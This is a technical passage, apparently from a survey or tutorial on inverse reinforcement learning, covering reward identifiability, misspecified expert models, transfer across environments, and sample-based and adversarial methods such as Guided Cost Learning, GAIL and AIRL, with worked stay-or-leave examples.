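AIRL splits its reward network into a state-only part g and a shaping part:

f(s,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Its disentanglement theorem assumes that the true reward is state-only, γ is above zero, and the environment is deterministic and decomposable. If training reaches its global optimum, g then equals the true reward plus a constant, and h equals the soft value V plus a constant. At the optimum f equals log π (with α = 1), which for a deterministic environment is r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s). Setting the two expressions for f equal and rearranging gives

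g(s) − h(s) − r(s) + V(s) = γ( V(s′) − h(s′) )

The left side doesn't depend on the action, so V − h must be the same for every state that can follow s. Links connect all the states, so V − h is the same for every state, and g − r is therefore constant too.

These assumptions are hard to satisfy. Gleave and Toyer note that AIRL may not reach the global optimum and that many environments are random or not decomposable. They couldn't determine whether the standard robot simulations and Atari games are decomposable. Cao and colleagues add that the original condition is imprecise about the role of actions. For example, an environment with only one action can be decomposable, but an agent's behaviour there reveals nothing about its reward because it has no choices.

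The assumption that the reward depends only on the state can also be wrong without any sign of it in the data. In stay-or-leave, the only state-only reward on the line is −1 for both actions. It reproduces the expert's behaviour perfectly, but attributes that behaviour to a penalty on every turn. If leaving returned the agent to the start, this reward would predict leaving half the time instead of 88% of the time.

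### Fixing one reward in advance

The Hotz–Miller method needs a known reward for one action in each state. Economists often choose doing nothing as this reference action, or anchor, and set its reward to zero. If the anchor action b has reward g(s), the solution formula gives

V(s) = g(s) − α log π(b|s) + γ Σ P(s′|s,b) V(s′)

This is the equation for the ordinary return of an agent that always takes action b and receives g(s) − α log π(b|s) each turn. It has exactly one solution, which determines every other reward.

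*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* generalises this to any known weighted average of the rewards in each state. The generalisation is useful when the expert rarely takes the anchor action or has no obvious "do nothing" option. The method estimates the policy with a classifier, then uses regression to solve a linear equation like the one above.

The assumptions we have covered lead to different predictions for the new environment in which leaving returns the agent to the start:

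| Assumption | r(stay) | r(leave) | Predicted chance of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving is worth 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.88 |
| Staying is worth 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.73 |
| The two rewards average 0 | −0.33 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| Leaving is worth 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.62 |
| The reward is state-only | −1 | −1 | 0.50 |

Each assumption gives a unique reward, but the prediction is right only if the assumption is true. A model with few features often includes such an assumption implicitly, as our one-feature model did by setting the reward for staying to 0.

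The observer can sometimes use data instead of the assumption. If the observer knows from separate records that the agent's average reward per decision is 2.10, then 0.45 r(stay) + 0.55 r(leave) = 2.10. Combining this equation with the line gives r(stay) = 1 and r(leave) = 3. The 2025 paper suggests medical records of patients' outcomes as a source of such averages.

When rewards can change over time, every turn adds its own ambiguity. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, choose the simplest explanation, which is either the reward that changes least often or the one that needs the fewest features. To find the reward that changes least often, their algorithm starts at the deadline, extends an interval backwards for as long as one fixed reward can explain the policy, and then begins a new interval. They proved that this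 finds the smallest possible number of changes in polynomial time. The number of features needed is the rank of a table whose columns each hold the rewards for one turn. Minimising the rank is hard, so they use a convex approximation. Both approaches did well in small grid worlds, but they depend on the assumption that the true reward is simple.

### When the data are imperfect

In practice, nearly failing the rank condition is almost as bad as failing it. Suppose leaving returns the agent to the start only 2% of the time and otherwise ends the episode. The expert's behaviour in this environment gives a second line of possible rewards, which in principle crosses the first at (1, 3). But the lines are only 0.23 degrees apart, so an error that moves one of them sideways by 0.01 shifts the crossing by about 2.5. If leaving always returns the agent to the start, the angle is 18 degrees and the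 same error shifts the crossing by only 0.03.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example where the recovered reward is the exact opposite of the true one. An agent earns 1 per turn in a good state and nothing in a bad one, with γ = 0.9. In the first environment, it moves to the bad state 75% of the time whatever it does. In the second, it moves there 25% of the time, except that one action in the bad state raises this probability by β. The rank condition holds for any β above zero. But when β = 0.01, the expert takes that action with probability about 0.498 and an agent with the opposite reward would take it with probability about 0.502, so telling the two agents apart takes tens of thousands of observed choices.

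The mistake becomes serious in a third environment, where the agent can choose to stay in the good state or move to the bad one. When it is in the good state, it stays with probability 0.66 under the true reward and 0.36 under the reversed reward.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the rank condition with principal angles, which extend the angle between two lines to larger sets of shaping terms. The smallest principal angle between two environments is always zero because both contain the constants, so the second smallest, θ₂, is the one that matters. If both experts are within ε̂ of optimal for the recovered reward, the loss in any new environment with the same states and actions is at most

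ε̂ / ( C sin²(θ₂/2) )

where the constant C depends on the problem. For Shannon entropy, C can be extremely small. With two actions, γ = 0.9, a temperature of 1 and rewards between −1 and 1, the guaranteed loss can be over a trillion times ε̂. The bound covers the worst case and explains what makes transfer hard, but we can't use it to decide how much data to collect. It also gets worse as the temperature falls, because a nearly deterministic expert reveals little about the actions it avoids.

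They also proved that a reward learned from a single expert transfers approximately to environments whose largest principal angle with the original is small. In the 2% version of stay-or-leave, the probability of leaving is 0.556 under the true rewards and 0.550 when the log probabilities are used as rewards. Because the environments are so similar, observing the expert in the second one adds almost no information about the reward, but using the wrong reward there also does little harm.

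In the experiments, two experts crossed a grid, one with wind blowing north and the other with wind blowing east. Stronger wind made the two environments more different and increased θ₂. The recovered rewards then transferred better, both to a south wind and to a windless grid with its controls shifted around.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for choosing the environments in which to watch the expert. The method first collects demonstrations from every available environment, then repeatedly picks the one expected to reveal the most about parts of the reward that are still uncertain but affect behaviour. The worst loss across the available environments shrinks roughly as 1/n in the number of rounds n. This rate doesn't depend on the number of environments, although the first phase takes longer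 when there are more. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward. The theory assumes that the reward is linear in known features and that the expert's temperature is known.

### Estimating a reward from a finite sample

With a single environment and no other information, we can pick one reward by convention and ask how much data we need to estimate it. In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) choose the reward with the smallest average square, weighting each state-action pair by how often it occurs in the long run under the expert's policy. They estimate that policy by maximum likelihood, take α times its logarithm, and subtract the part that shaping can explain.

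Subtracting that part is a projection, which can't make errors larger. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the squared error in the reward is therefore no worse than the error in the estimated policy. If the expert's Q function has smoothness β (roughly, the number of derivatives it has) and the state has d dimensions, the squared error after N observations shrinks at the rate

N^(−2β/(2β + d))

up to logarithmic factors, and the paper proves that no method can achieve a faster rate. With β = 2 and four dimensions, halving the squared error takes four times as much data. With 20 dimensions it takes 64 times as much. The proof of the upper bound requires the expert to give every action at least some minimum probability, since the logarithm of a tiny probability is hard to estimate.

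More data brings the estimate closer to the conventional reward, which may differ from the expert's reward. In the version of stay-or-leave where leaving always returns the agent to the start, the estimates converge to −1.76 for staying and 0.24 for leaving. The true rewards are 1 and 3, so the estimates have the correct difference of 2 but the wrong values.

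## When the expert does not fit the model

MCE IRL assumes that the expert is soft-optimal, discounts the future at a known rate, acts in an environment with known transition probabilities, and chooses from a known list of actions. Real people violate all four assumptions to some degree. How much this matters depends on which assumption fails and what the observer will use the reward for.

### Experts who are not soft-optimal

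Data from one environment can't by itself refute soft-optimality, because any policy that gives every action some probability is soft-optimal for some reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* notes that this need not be the expert's actual reward. The assumption is testable only if the observer restricts the reward, for example to a few features, or watches the expert in more than one environment.

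*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out which departures from a model are harmless. It covers optimal, soft-optimal and Boltzmann-rational experts. Boltzmann-rational experts follow Ramachandran and Amir's model with the values multiplied by β, which sets how consistent the experts are. The observer has unlimited data but may use the wrong model. The table shows when the observer can be sure that the inferred reward ranks all policies correctly, or at least has the same optimal policies as the true reward.

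| Observer's model | When the ranking of policies is safe | When the optimal policies are safe |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Never, even if the model is right | Only if the model is right and the expert takes each optimal action at least sometimes |
| Soft-optimal (MCE) | If nothing but the temperature is wrong | If nothing but the temperature is wrong, and in other cases with no simple description |
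| Boltzmann | If nothing but β is wrong | If the expert takes every action sometimes and the optimal ones most often |

Optimal behaviour doesn't determine how a reward ranks all policies, because two rewards can have the same optimal policies and still rank the others differently. A wrong temperature is harmless because it only multiplies the inferred reward by a constant. Confusing the Boltzmann and MCE models can be more serious. Suppose staying in stay-or-leave gives a reward of 1.6, so that staying forever (worth 3.2) beats leaving (worth 3). A Boltzmann expert with β = 1 then stays 55% of the time. An observer who uses the MCE model and knows that leaving is worth 3 infers a reward of only 1.30 for staying, which makes leaving the better plan. The observer attributes some of the staying to the value of having more random choices later, which this expert doesn't care about.

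The opposite mistake is also possible. With the original rewards of 1 and 3 and a temperature of 2, a soft-optimal expert stays 53% of the time even though leaving is optimal. An observer who uses the Boltzmann model would conclude that staying is optimal.

These results don't distinguish small errors from large ones. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) therefore measure the distance between two rewards. They remove the parts of each reward that don't affect the ranking of policies, such as potential shaping, scale what is left to length 1, and take half the distance between the two scaled rewards. A distance of 0 means the rewards rank all policies identically, and 1 means they rank them in opposite orders.

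They proved that if a model's policy changes continuously with the reward, as it does in the MCE and Boltzmann models, an arbitrarily small error in the observed policy can lead to a distance arbitrarily close to 1. This can happen when the expert is almost indifferent between options. In stay-or-leave, the soft-optimal agent stays 61.6% of the time if the reward for leaving is 0.01 more than twice the reward for staying, and 62.0% of the time if it is 0.01 less. These two rewards rank policies in opposite orders, so a tiny error in the observed frequency can reverse the inferred ranking. However, acting on the wrong ranking loses at most 0.01 here. The distance does not reflect how much is at stake, so the theorem is less alarming than it sounds for an observer who stays in the same environment.

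### A wrong discount factor

Suppose we fit the one-feature model, with a reward of 0 for staying and θ for leaving, to the agent that stays 45% of the time. The answer depends on the discount factor we assume:

θ = 0.799/(1 − γ) − 0.598

| Assumed γ | Inferred θ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 (correct) | 1.00 |
| 0.51 | 1.03 |
| 0.9 | 7.39 |
| 0.99 | 79.3 |

With γ = 0.9, waiting reduces the agent's return only slightly and gives it many more random choices, so only a large reward could make it leave 55% of the time. Every row of the table reproduces the data perfectly and implies that leaving is optimal, but their predictions differ if the rewards change. If leaving now carries a penalty of 3, an agent with θ = 1 should stay forever, while an agent with θ = 7.39 should still leave.

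In 2024, Skalse and Abate proved that a reward inferred with a nearly correct discount factor may not rank policies similarly to the true reward. However close the assumed discount factor is to the true one, we can't guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred and true rewards, which is an angle of 60 degrees between them after scaling. The theorem covers optimal, Boltzmann and MCE experts, and requires only that the choice of action affects the next state in at least one state. In 2022, they had proved that a wrong discount factor can change which policies are optimal, but presumed that a nearly correct one would give a similar ranking.

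The proof relies on potential shaping, which is harmless only if it uses the right discount factor. For example, rewards of −49.8 for staying and −100.6 for leaving fit the expert's behaviour exactly if we assume γ = 0.51. Under the true γ of 0.5, staying forever is worth −99.6, so these rewards wrongly rank staying above leaving. The example needs very large rewards because the error in γ is so small. The one-feature model rules out such rewards, so its answer moves only from 1.00 to 1.03. Skalse and Abate also suggest restricting the set of rewards, but warn that the true reward must remain in the set.

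Discount factors are hard to estimate, and published estimates for people vary widely. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studies experts who share a reward but have different, unknown discount factors, such as doctors who differ in how quickly they take patients off ventilators. It shows that if MCE IRL is run with the wrong discount factors, either no reward fits all the experts, or exactly one does, up to a constant, and it may not be the true reward.

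For example, suppose two experts in stay-or-leave have discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8, but we assume 0.5 and 0.9. The only rewards that fit both experts are then 0.32 for staying and 1.64 for leaving, while the true rewards are 1 and 3. We can't detect the mistake from these two experts' data. We usually could if we added a third expert with another discount factor, because no pair of rewards would then fit all three. In experiments with more than two experts, Yao and colleagues found that only a small set of discount factors allowed any reward to fit all the experts.

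People may not have a constant discount factor. Behavioural research suggests that hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward at time t a weight of 1/(1 + kt), describes them better. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of someone deciding whether to join a gym. Joining costs 1, exercising costs 16 one step later, and the benefits are worth 30 one step after that. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the person joins. Once they have joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they don't exercise.

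An observer who assumes an optimal expert with a constant discount factor, and knows that going home is worth nothing, has to conclude that this person doesn't mind paying for a membership they never use. Using the right discount function doesn't fully solve the problem. Skalse and Abate developed three models of noisy agents with general discounting, and showed that even unlimited data from such agents generally isn't enough to identify the correct optimal policy. This is partly because the person's plans change over time, so "optimal" is no longer clearly defined. Only exponential discounting avoids these changes of plan in every case.

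### Wrong transition probabilities

If the reward depends on the next state, behaviour reveals only its average over the possible next states. Suppose an expert is offered a gamble with even odds and an average return of −2. If we mistakenly believe that the chance of winning is 51%, then rewards of −200 for winning and 204 for losing fit the expert's behaviour. Under the true odds, these rewards make the gamble worth about +2. Skalse and Abate proved that any error in the transition probabilities, however small, also rules out a guarantee below 0.5. As with discounting, a tiny error has an effect this large only when the rewards are enormous.

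Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, asked how much performance is lost when the expert and learner act in different environments. Their learner uses MCE IRL to match how often the expert visits each state, and has a reward that depends only on the state. Compared with a learner whose expert acts in the learner's own environment, it loses at most

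γ Rmax d / (1 − γ)²

where Rmax is the largest absolute reward and d is the largest difference between the two environments' transition probabilities, summed over next states.

Their example has a start state, a good state that gives a reward of 1 per turn forever, and a bad state that gives −1 per turn forever. One action leads to the good state and the other to the bad state, but in the expert's environment the good action sometimes leads to the bad state instead. Suppose this happens 10% of the time and γ = 0.9. The expert always takes the good action, so it ends up in the bad state 10% of the time. In the learner's environment the good action never fails, so the learner can only match the expert's state visits by taking the bad action 10% of the time. Its return is then 7.2, instead of the 9 it would get by always taking the good action.

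The loss of 1.8 is well below the general bound, which is 18 here. The fitted reward is also better than the policy, because it is still higher in the good state than in the bad one, so a planner that maximised it without an entropy bonus would always take the good action. If the learner's good action failed 20% of the time instead, no policy could match the expert's visits, and the fitted weights would grow without limit.

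Viano and colleagues proposed training the learner against an opponent that sometimes takes control and makes the worst possible move. In the example, an opponent that takes control 10% of the time accounts for all the visits to the bad state, so the learner always takes the good action and the loss disappears. In four grid worlds and Objectworld, they replaced up to 20% of the expert's transitions with random jumps. Standard MCE IRL got worse as the mismatch grew, while the robust version stayed close to the best possible performance. The robust version did slightly worse than the standard method in some cases where the expert's environment had little noise. It also needs a rough estimate of the mismatch, because too weak an opponent gives little protection and too strong an opponent makes the learner overcautious.

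### How the actions are listed

The soft-optimal policy depends on how we divide behaviour into actions. If there are only two actions and their values are equal, the policy chooses each with probability 1/2. If we list one of them twice, each of the three entries gets probability 1/3, so the duplicated action's total probability rises to 2/3 even though the available behaviours are the same.

The cause is a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. With α = 1, the ratio of two actions' probabilities is exp(Q(a) − Q(b)), regardless of which other actions are available. Adding a new action therefore reduces the probability of every existing action by the same factor, even if the new action is a copy of just one of them.

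Dividing the actions differently from the expert can distort the inferred reward. Suppose the room in stay-or-leave has several doors. The expert thinks only of staying or leaving, but we list each door as a separate action. With two doors and a known reward of 1 for staying, the inferred reward for leaving falls from 3 to 3 − log 2 = 2.31. With three doors it falls to 1.90, and we would wrongly conclude that staying forever, which is worth 2, is the better plan.

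One solution is to measure entropy relative to a reference measure λ, as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour do. The policy is then proportional to λ(a) exp(Q(s,a)/α). With ordinary entropy, every action on the list has a weight of 1. If we give each of two copies a weight of 1/2, their total probability returns to 1/2. With continuous actions we must choose a measure, since a policy that is uniform over speeds isn't uniform over the squares of those speeds. We can't tell from the data which measure is right, so we have to decide which actions the expert regards as different.

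Our list of the expert's options may also include some that the expert never had. If a door was locked and we don't know it, we will take the expert's staying as evidence that they dislike leaving. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues (2020) showing that errors about which choices were available can be catastrophic.

### Generalised entropies

Duplication also affects routes. Mai, Chan and Jaillet (2019), in *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider three equally good routes, two of which are identical except for a very short stretch. The standard model gives each route a probability of 1/3. They argue that drivers would treat the two overlapping routes as one, so the probabilities should be close to 1/2 for the separate route and 1/4 for each of the others. Ziebart and colleagues had criticised the action model for this same 1/2, 1/4,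 1/4 split. The better answer depends on how much the routes overlap.

Their model replaces the usual entropy bonus of −log π(a|s) with

−ν(s) − μ(s) log π(a|s)

where μ(s) is positive. In effect, each state has its own temperature μ(s) and a fixed adjustment to its reward. In the route example, let μ be the temperature at the point where the overlapping routes separate, and keep a temperature of 1 at the start. The separate route then has a probability of 1/(1 + 2^μ), which is 1/3 when μ = 1 and approaches 1/2 as μ approaches 0. The random choice between two nearly identical routes no longer makes them more attractive.

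Mai and colleagues report that their model beat the standard ones at recovering rewards and reproducing the demonstrated paths, on real taxi trips and in a grid world. It also keeps a worst-case guarantee, for a correspondingly modified log loss. But it adds ambiguity, because an unrestricted temperature is another unknown for every state. Mai and colleagues suggest tying the temperatures to a few features, such as how much the routes through a state overlap. The model doesn't help when the copies are actions in the same state, since equal actions there still get equal probabilities at any temperature.

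### Values or irrationality?

So far we have assumed that we could in principle find the right model of the expert. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone can't tell us which model is right. They describe a person as a reward plus a planner, which is any rule that turns rewards into a policy and so includes all the person's biases. Many pairs produce the same policy. An agent that always leaves in stay-or-leave might be:

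- a rational agent with rewards of 1 for staying and 3 for leaving
- an agent with no preferences that leaves out of habit
- an agent that looks only at immediate rewards, and gets 1 for leaving and 0 for staying
- an agent that always does what is worst for itself, with rewards of −1 and −3

Watching the agent in more environments can't settle the question, because each pair of planner and reward can be extended to match whatever the agent does there. With no assumptions about the planner, any policy an assistant follows to help the agent could incur a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one.

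Choosing the simplest explanation does not reliably identify the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and reward. Every such pair contains enough information to compute the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The habit and immediate-reward explanations add only a few lines to a program for the policy, so they are nearly as simple as any pair can be. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also adds little to the program, so a sensible explanation is about as simple as its opposite.

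They also argue that the sensible explanation is more complex than these degenerate ones. For example, the last digits of people's social security numbers can influence how much they will pay for goods, and a full explanation would have to specify how strongly for each kind of purchase. People from different cultures also disagree about what is rational. This part of the argument is a conjecture.

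One reply is that the sensible explanation could be complex and still be the simplest way to generate the behaviour, if people's actions come from something like goals and biases. The argument may also prove too much, since physicists use simplicity to find better laws even though "laws" that list every event could also explain the history of the universe. This reply weakens the conjecture but doesn't address the reversed signs. A follow-up essay, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, notes that no data can change the relative probability of two theories that make identical predictions, and that the difference doesn't matter for prediction. It matters a great deal for an assistant that must decide whether to maximise a reward or its opposite.

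People often agree about each other's goals and mistakes, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and propose building a small set of them into the algorithm. The MCE model is a strong assumption of this kind, since it fixes the planner in advance. This rules out the reversed explanation, but if people plan differently from the model, it will treat their biases as preferences.

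### How well the model predicts people

Evidence suggests that the standard models get details of human behavior wrong. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites a 2021 study by Orsini and colleagues that found observable differences between human data and data simulated from these models. People are also often sensitive to risk, while most IRL models assume that they care only about average returns.

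Experiments on how much a wrong model of the expert matters are more encouraging than the worst-case theorems. Skalse and Abate also cite Chan and colleagues (2021), who built many known human biases into IRL. They found that the wrong model could cause large errors in the inferred reward, but a more accurate model reduced them. Another option is to learn the planner from data, but Shah and colleagues (2019) ran into significant practical difficulties when they tried it.

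The case for MCE IRL is stronger if the goal is prediction. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that noisy rationality has explained human behaviour better on various data sets, but add that repeated, systematic mistakes can distort the inference. The log-loss guarantee and the error bounds of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour both hold for experts who aren't soft-optimal. If the best predictor the chosen rewards allow predicts well, it can be useful even when the reward behind it is false.

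For example, the model with θ = 7.39 and γ = 0.9 predicts the stay-or-leave agent's choices in the original environment exactly as well as the true model does. But if the reward for leaving falls by 1, the model predicts that the agent will stay 49% of the time, while the agent actually stays 62% of the time.

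## Learning rewards from samples and adversarial training

Even when the model describes the expert well, fitting it can take too much computation. As Ho and Ermon point out, the exact algorithm solves a reinforcement learning problem at every gradient step. It also requires the transition probabilities, which are unknown for tasks such as pouring almonds into a cup with a robot arm. Researchers first replaced the linear reward with a neural network but kept the planning step. Later methods replaced planning with samples, and then trained the reward as part of a classifier.

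### Neural rewards with the planning left in

When a neural network with parameters θ computes the rewards, the gradient of the discounted log-likelihood is still the expert's total of ∇r minus the model's. In terms of visits, this is

Σ ( ρ_E(s,a) − ρ(s,a) ) ∇r_θ(s,a)

*Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner, 2015) builds an algorithm on the undiscounted version of this formula. The algorithm plans with the current rewards, computes the difference in visits, and backpropagates it through the network as an error signal. A linear reward is the special case of a single-layer network.

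They tested it on two small grid worlds, with demonstrations in which 30% of the actions were random. In Objectworld, a 32-by-32 grid, the reward depends on the distances to objects of two colours. The linear model fitted this reward badly. The network matched the best earlier method, which used Gaussian processes (a regression technique based on similarity), but needed more demonstrations to do so.

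The second test, Binaryworld, colours every square red or blue at random. A square has a positive reward if exactly four of the nine squares in the 3×3 block centred on it are blue, a negative reward if exactly five are, and zero otherwise. No weighted sum of the nine colours can fit this. The average of such a sum over all patterns with k blue squares changes by the same amount each time k rises by one, but the true reward rises, falls and rises again as k goes from 3 to 6. Rewards for similar patterns don't help much either, because changing one square can reverse the reward. The network clearly beat the Gaussian process method, which gave inaccurate rewards for many of the patterns, out of 512 possible, that were missing from its training data.

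### Planning on a worldwide road network

The largest application of IRL, the Google Maps project, also kept the planning step. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes an MDP with 200 million states, where states are road segments and actions are turns. The transitions are known and deterministic, so ordinary shortest-path algorithms make planning feasible.

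Each destination creates a slightly different MDP, which is a good reason to learn a reward instead of a policy. A table of rewards needs one number for each turn, whereas a table of policies needs one for each combination of turn and destination. Google can also compute the rewards in advance and answer each request with a fast search for the best route.

The researchers reduced the computation needed for training by dividing the world into regions with separate reward models and merging road segments that offered no choice. They also started soft value iteration from the value of the best route to the destination, which is closer to the answer than the usual starting point. Their main new algorithm, receding horizon inverse planning (RHIP), follows the soft policy for the first H turns and the best route after that. It reduces to maximum margin planning when H = 0, to Ramachandran and Amir's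 action model when H = 1, and to MaxEnt IRL when H is unlimited. The most accurate setting was H = 10, which also trained 70% faster than MaxEnt IRL.

The table shows how often the predicted route exactly matched the driver's route in nine test cities. The parameter counts are for the whole world.

| Reward model | Parameters | Maximum margin | Action model | MaxEnt IRL | RHIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
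| Linear | 3,900 | 42.4% | 45.2% | 45.2% | 45.5% |
| Neural network | 144,000 | 42.4% | 46.2% | 45.4% | 46.3% |
| One parameter per road link | 360 million | 48.5% | 49.0% | 49.2% | 49.3% |
| Network plus one per link | 360 million | 46.8% | 49.9% | 50.1% | 50.3% |

Google's hand-tuned baseline scored 42.7% in these cities. For driving worldwide, RHIP with the largest reward model raised exact matches from 42.8% to 49.6%, a relative gain of about 16%. The relative gain for mopeds and scooters in the test cities was about 24%.

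Most of the improvement came from the reward model. Within any row, the three probabilistic algorithms are less than one percentage point apart, and RHIP beat the next best IRL method by only 0.4% for driving and 0.2% for two-wheelers. The researchers call these differences statistically significant, but they used a p-value threshold of 0.122, much looser than usual.

The 360 million parameters also probably don't all describe preferences. In Nottingham, the map data wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, which is never closed. The model learned a large bonus for that road, which cancelled the error. This helps find routes, but the bonus corrects the map rather than describing what drivers prefer. The extra parameters could also make the model's probabilities worse. With one parameter per link and no network, the average log probability that MaxEnt IRL gave to a real route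 fell from −4.4 to −26.7, even though its best guess was right more often. Adding the network raised it to −2.9.

### Estimating the gradient from samples

Robots rarely come with known transition probabilities. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, replaced the planning with samples. They started from MaxEnt IRL's path probabilities, exp(r_θ(τ))/Z, where r_θ(τ) is the total reward of path τ. The gradient is again the average of ∇r_θ(τ) over the demonstrations minus its average under the model, which equals the gradient of log Z. The average under the model needs paths from the model, which normally means solving the forward problem. Importance sampling avoids this by drawing paths from some other distribution q and correcting for the difference with weights:

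w(τ) = exp(r_θ(τ)) / q(τ)

The average weight under q is Σ q(τ)w(τ) = Σ exp(r_θ(τ)) = Z. Differentiating log Z then gives

E[ ∇r_θ(τ) ] = E_q[ w(τ) ∇r_θ(τ) ] / E_q[ w(τ) ]

Both averages on the right need only samples from q.

The formula holds for any q that can produce every path, but a poor choice makes the estimates unreliable. Suppose one path has probability 0.5 under the model, but q produces it only once in 1,000 samples on average. A batch of 100 samples misses that path about 90% of the time, and its estimated probability is then 0. If the path appears once, the estimate jumps to 0.91. If q matched the model, all the weights would be equal and the estimate would usually be between 0.4 and 0.6.

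The best q is therefore the model itself, which changes whenever the reward does. Guided Cost Learning updates q and the reward together. After each change to the reward, it improves the sampling policy q with a little reinforcement learning, maximising reward plus entropy, and then uses the new samples to improve the reward. The policy does not have to be exactly optimal, because the weights correct for any remaining difference between q and the model.

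Finn and colleagues also had to include the demonstrations among the samples. Otherwise, the algorithm can raise the rewards of the demonstrated paths without raising its estimate of Z, and in practice the objective often grew without limit. Two penalties kept the neural reward smooth and encouraged it to rise steadily along each demonstration, which suits goal-reaching tasks.

The researchers tested the method on a PR2 robot, with 25 to 30 human demonstrations of each of two tasks. The comparison method, relative entropy IRL, uses the same kind of weights but never updates its sampling distribution. The last column shows the results of training a new policy from scratch on the learned reward.

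| Task | Relative entropy IRL | Guided Cost Learning | New policy from the learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a dish in a rack | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring almonds into a cup | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |

When Finn and colleagues tried writing a reward for the dish task by hand, the robot cracked a plate. The pouring result is less encouraging for IRL, because the learned reward alone usually wasn't enough for new cup positions. The policy succeeded there if reward learning continued at those positions. They concluded that for complex skills, the learned rewards tend to explain the demonstrations only locally.

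Gleave and Toyer add that the method is well founded only in deterministic environments. In stochastic environments, it has the same flaw as the path formula: it treats lucky outcomes as if the agent could choose them.

### How a penalty on rewards becomes a classifier

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), Ho and Ermon's method, goes further and removes the reward from the problem. They let the reward be any function of the state and action, and add a convex penalty ψ(r) to discourage implausible rewards. In terms of occupancy measures, IRL then becomes

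min over r, max over ρ, of H̄(ρ) + Σ (ρ − ρ_E) r + ψ(r)

This is the dual problem from feature matching, with a more general reward and a penalty. The expression is concave in ρ and convex in r, so we can swap the minimum and the maximum. For a fixed ρ, the lowest value of the last two terms is −ψ*(ρ_E − ρ), where

ψ*(d) = max over r of Σ d r − ψ(r)

is the convex conjugate of ψ. The remaining problem is to maximise

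H̄(ρ) − ψ*(ρ_E − ρ)

The reward no longer appears. We look for a random policy whose visits are close to the expert's, where the penalty determines what "close" means.

If ψ is zero for weighted sums of the features and infinite for every other reward, ψ* is zero when the feature totals match and infinite otherwise, which gives ordinary MCE IRL. With no penalty, the learner's visits must match the demonstrations' for every state and action. That is too strict for real data, because the learner could never do anything that the demonstrations happen not to contain.

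Ho and Ermon wanted a penalty between these extremes. Theirs allows only positive rewards and equals

ψ(r) = Σ ρ_E(s,a) ( r − log(1 − e⁻ʳ) )

To find the conjugate, we can treat each state and action separately. The quantity to maximise over r is

(ρ_E − ρ) r − ρ_E ( r − log(1 − e⁻ʳ) ) = ρ_E log(1 − e⁻ʳ) − ρ r

Now let D = 1 − e⁻ʳ, which lies between 0 and 1. Since −r = log(1 − D), the expression becomes

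ρ_E log D + ρ log(1 − D)

This is the log-likelihood of a classifier that estimates the probability D that a state and action came from the expert rather than the learner. Finding the best reward is therefore the same as training the classifier, and the reward is r = −log(1 − D). The best classifier has D = ρ_E/(ρ_E + ρ). Substituting this D back shows that, up to a constant, ψ* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of distance between two distributions that is zero only when they are equal.

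The algorithm alternates between two steps. It trains a neural classifier, called the discriminator, to tell the learner's state–action pairs from the expert's. It then improves the policy with reinforcement learning, using −log(1 − D) as the reward, where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a pair came from the expert. Generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic images, train a generator against a discriminator in the same way.

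In 2016, Ho and Ermon compared GAIL with behavioural cloning and two feature-matching methods on nine simulated control tasks. GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, however few demonstrations it had. On the hardest task, making a humanoid robot walk, it matched the expert with every amount of data, while cloning never got above 60%. Cloning did better on one task, reaching for a target with a simple arm. For a four-legged robot, the feature-matching methods produced policies that were worse than acting at random.

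In practice, GAIL makes little use of maximum entropy. Ho and Ermon multiplied the entropy bonus by a weight λ, but set λ to zero in eight of the nine tasks. In the ninth, a weight of 0.001 improved the results slightly.

When training succeeds, the reward also stops providing information about the expert. Once the learner matches the expert, even the best classifier cannot tell them apart, so D = 1/2 and the reward is log 2 = 0.69 for every state and action. In stay-or-leave, staying and leaving would both have a reward of 0.69. A small entropy weight changes this only slightly. The rewards during training reflect how the current learner differs from the expert, so they are of little use for training any other learner.

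### A discriminator that contains a reward

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changed the form of the discriminator so that a reward remains at the end. In AIRL, it is

D(s,a) = exp(f(s,a)) / ( exp(f(s,a)) + π(a|s) )

Only the function f is trained. The learner's own action probability π(a|s) is already known, so the algorithm simply inserts it.

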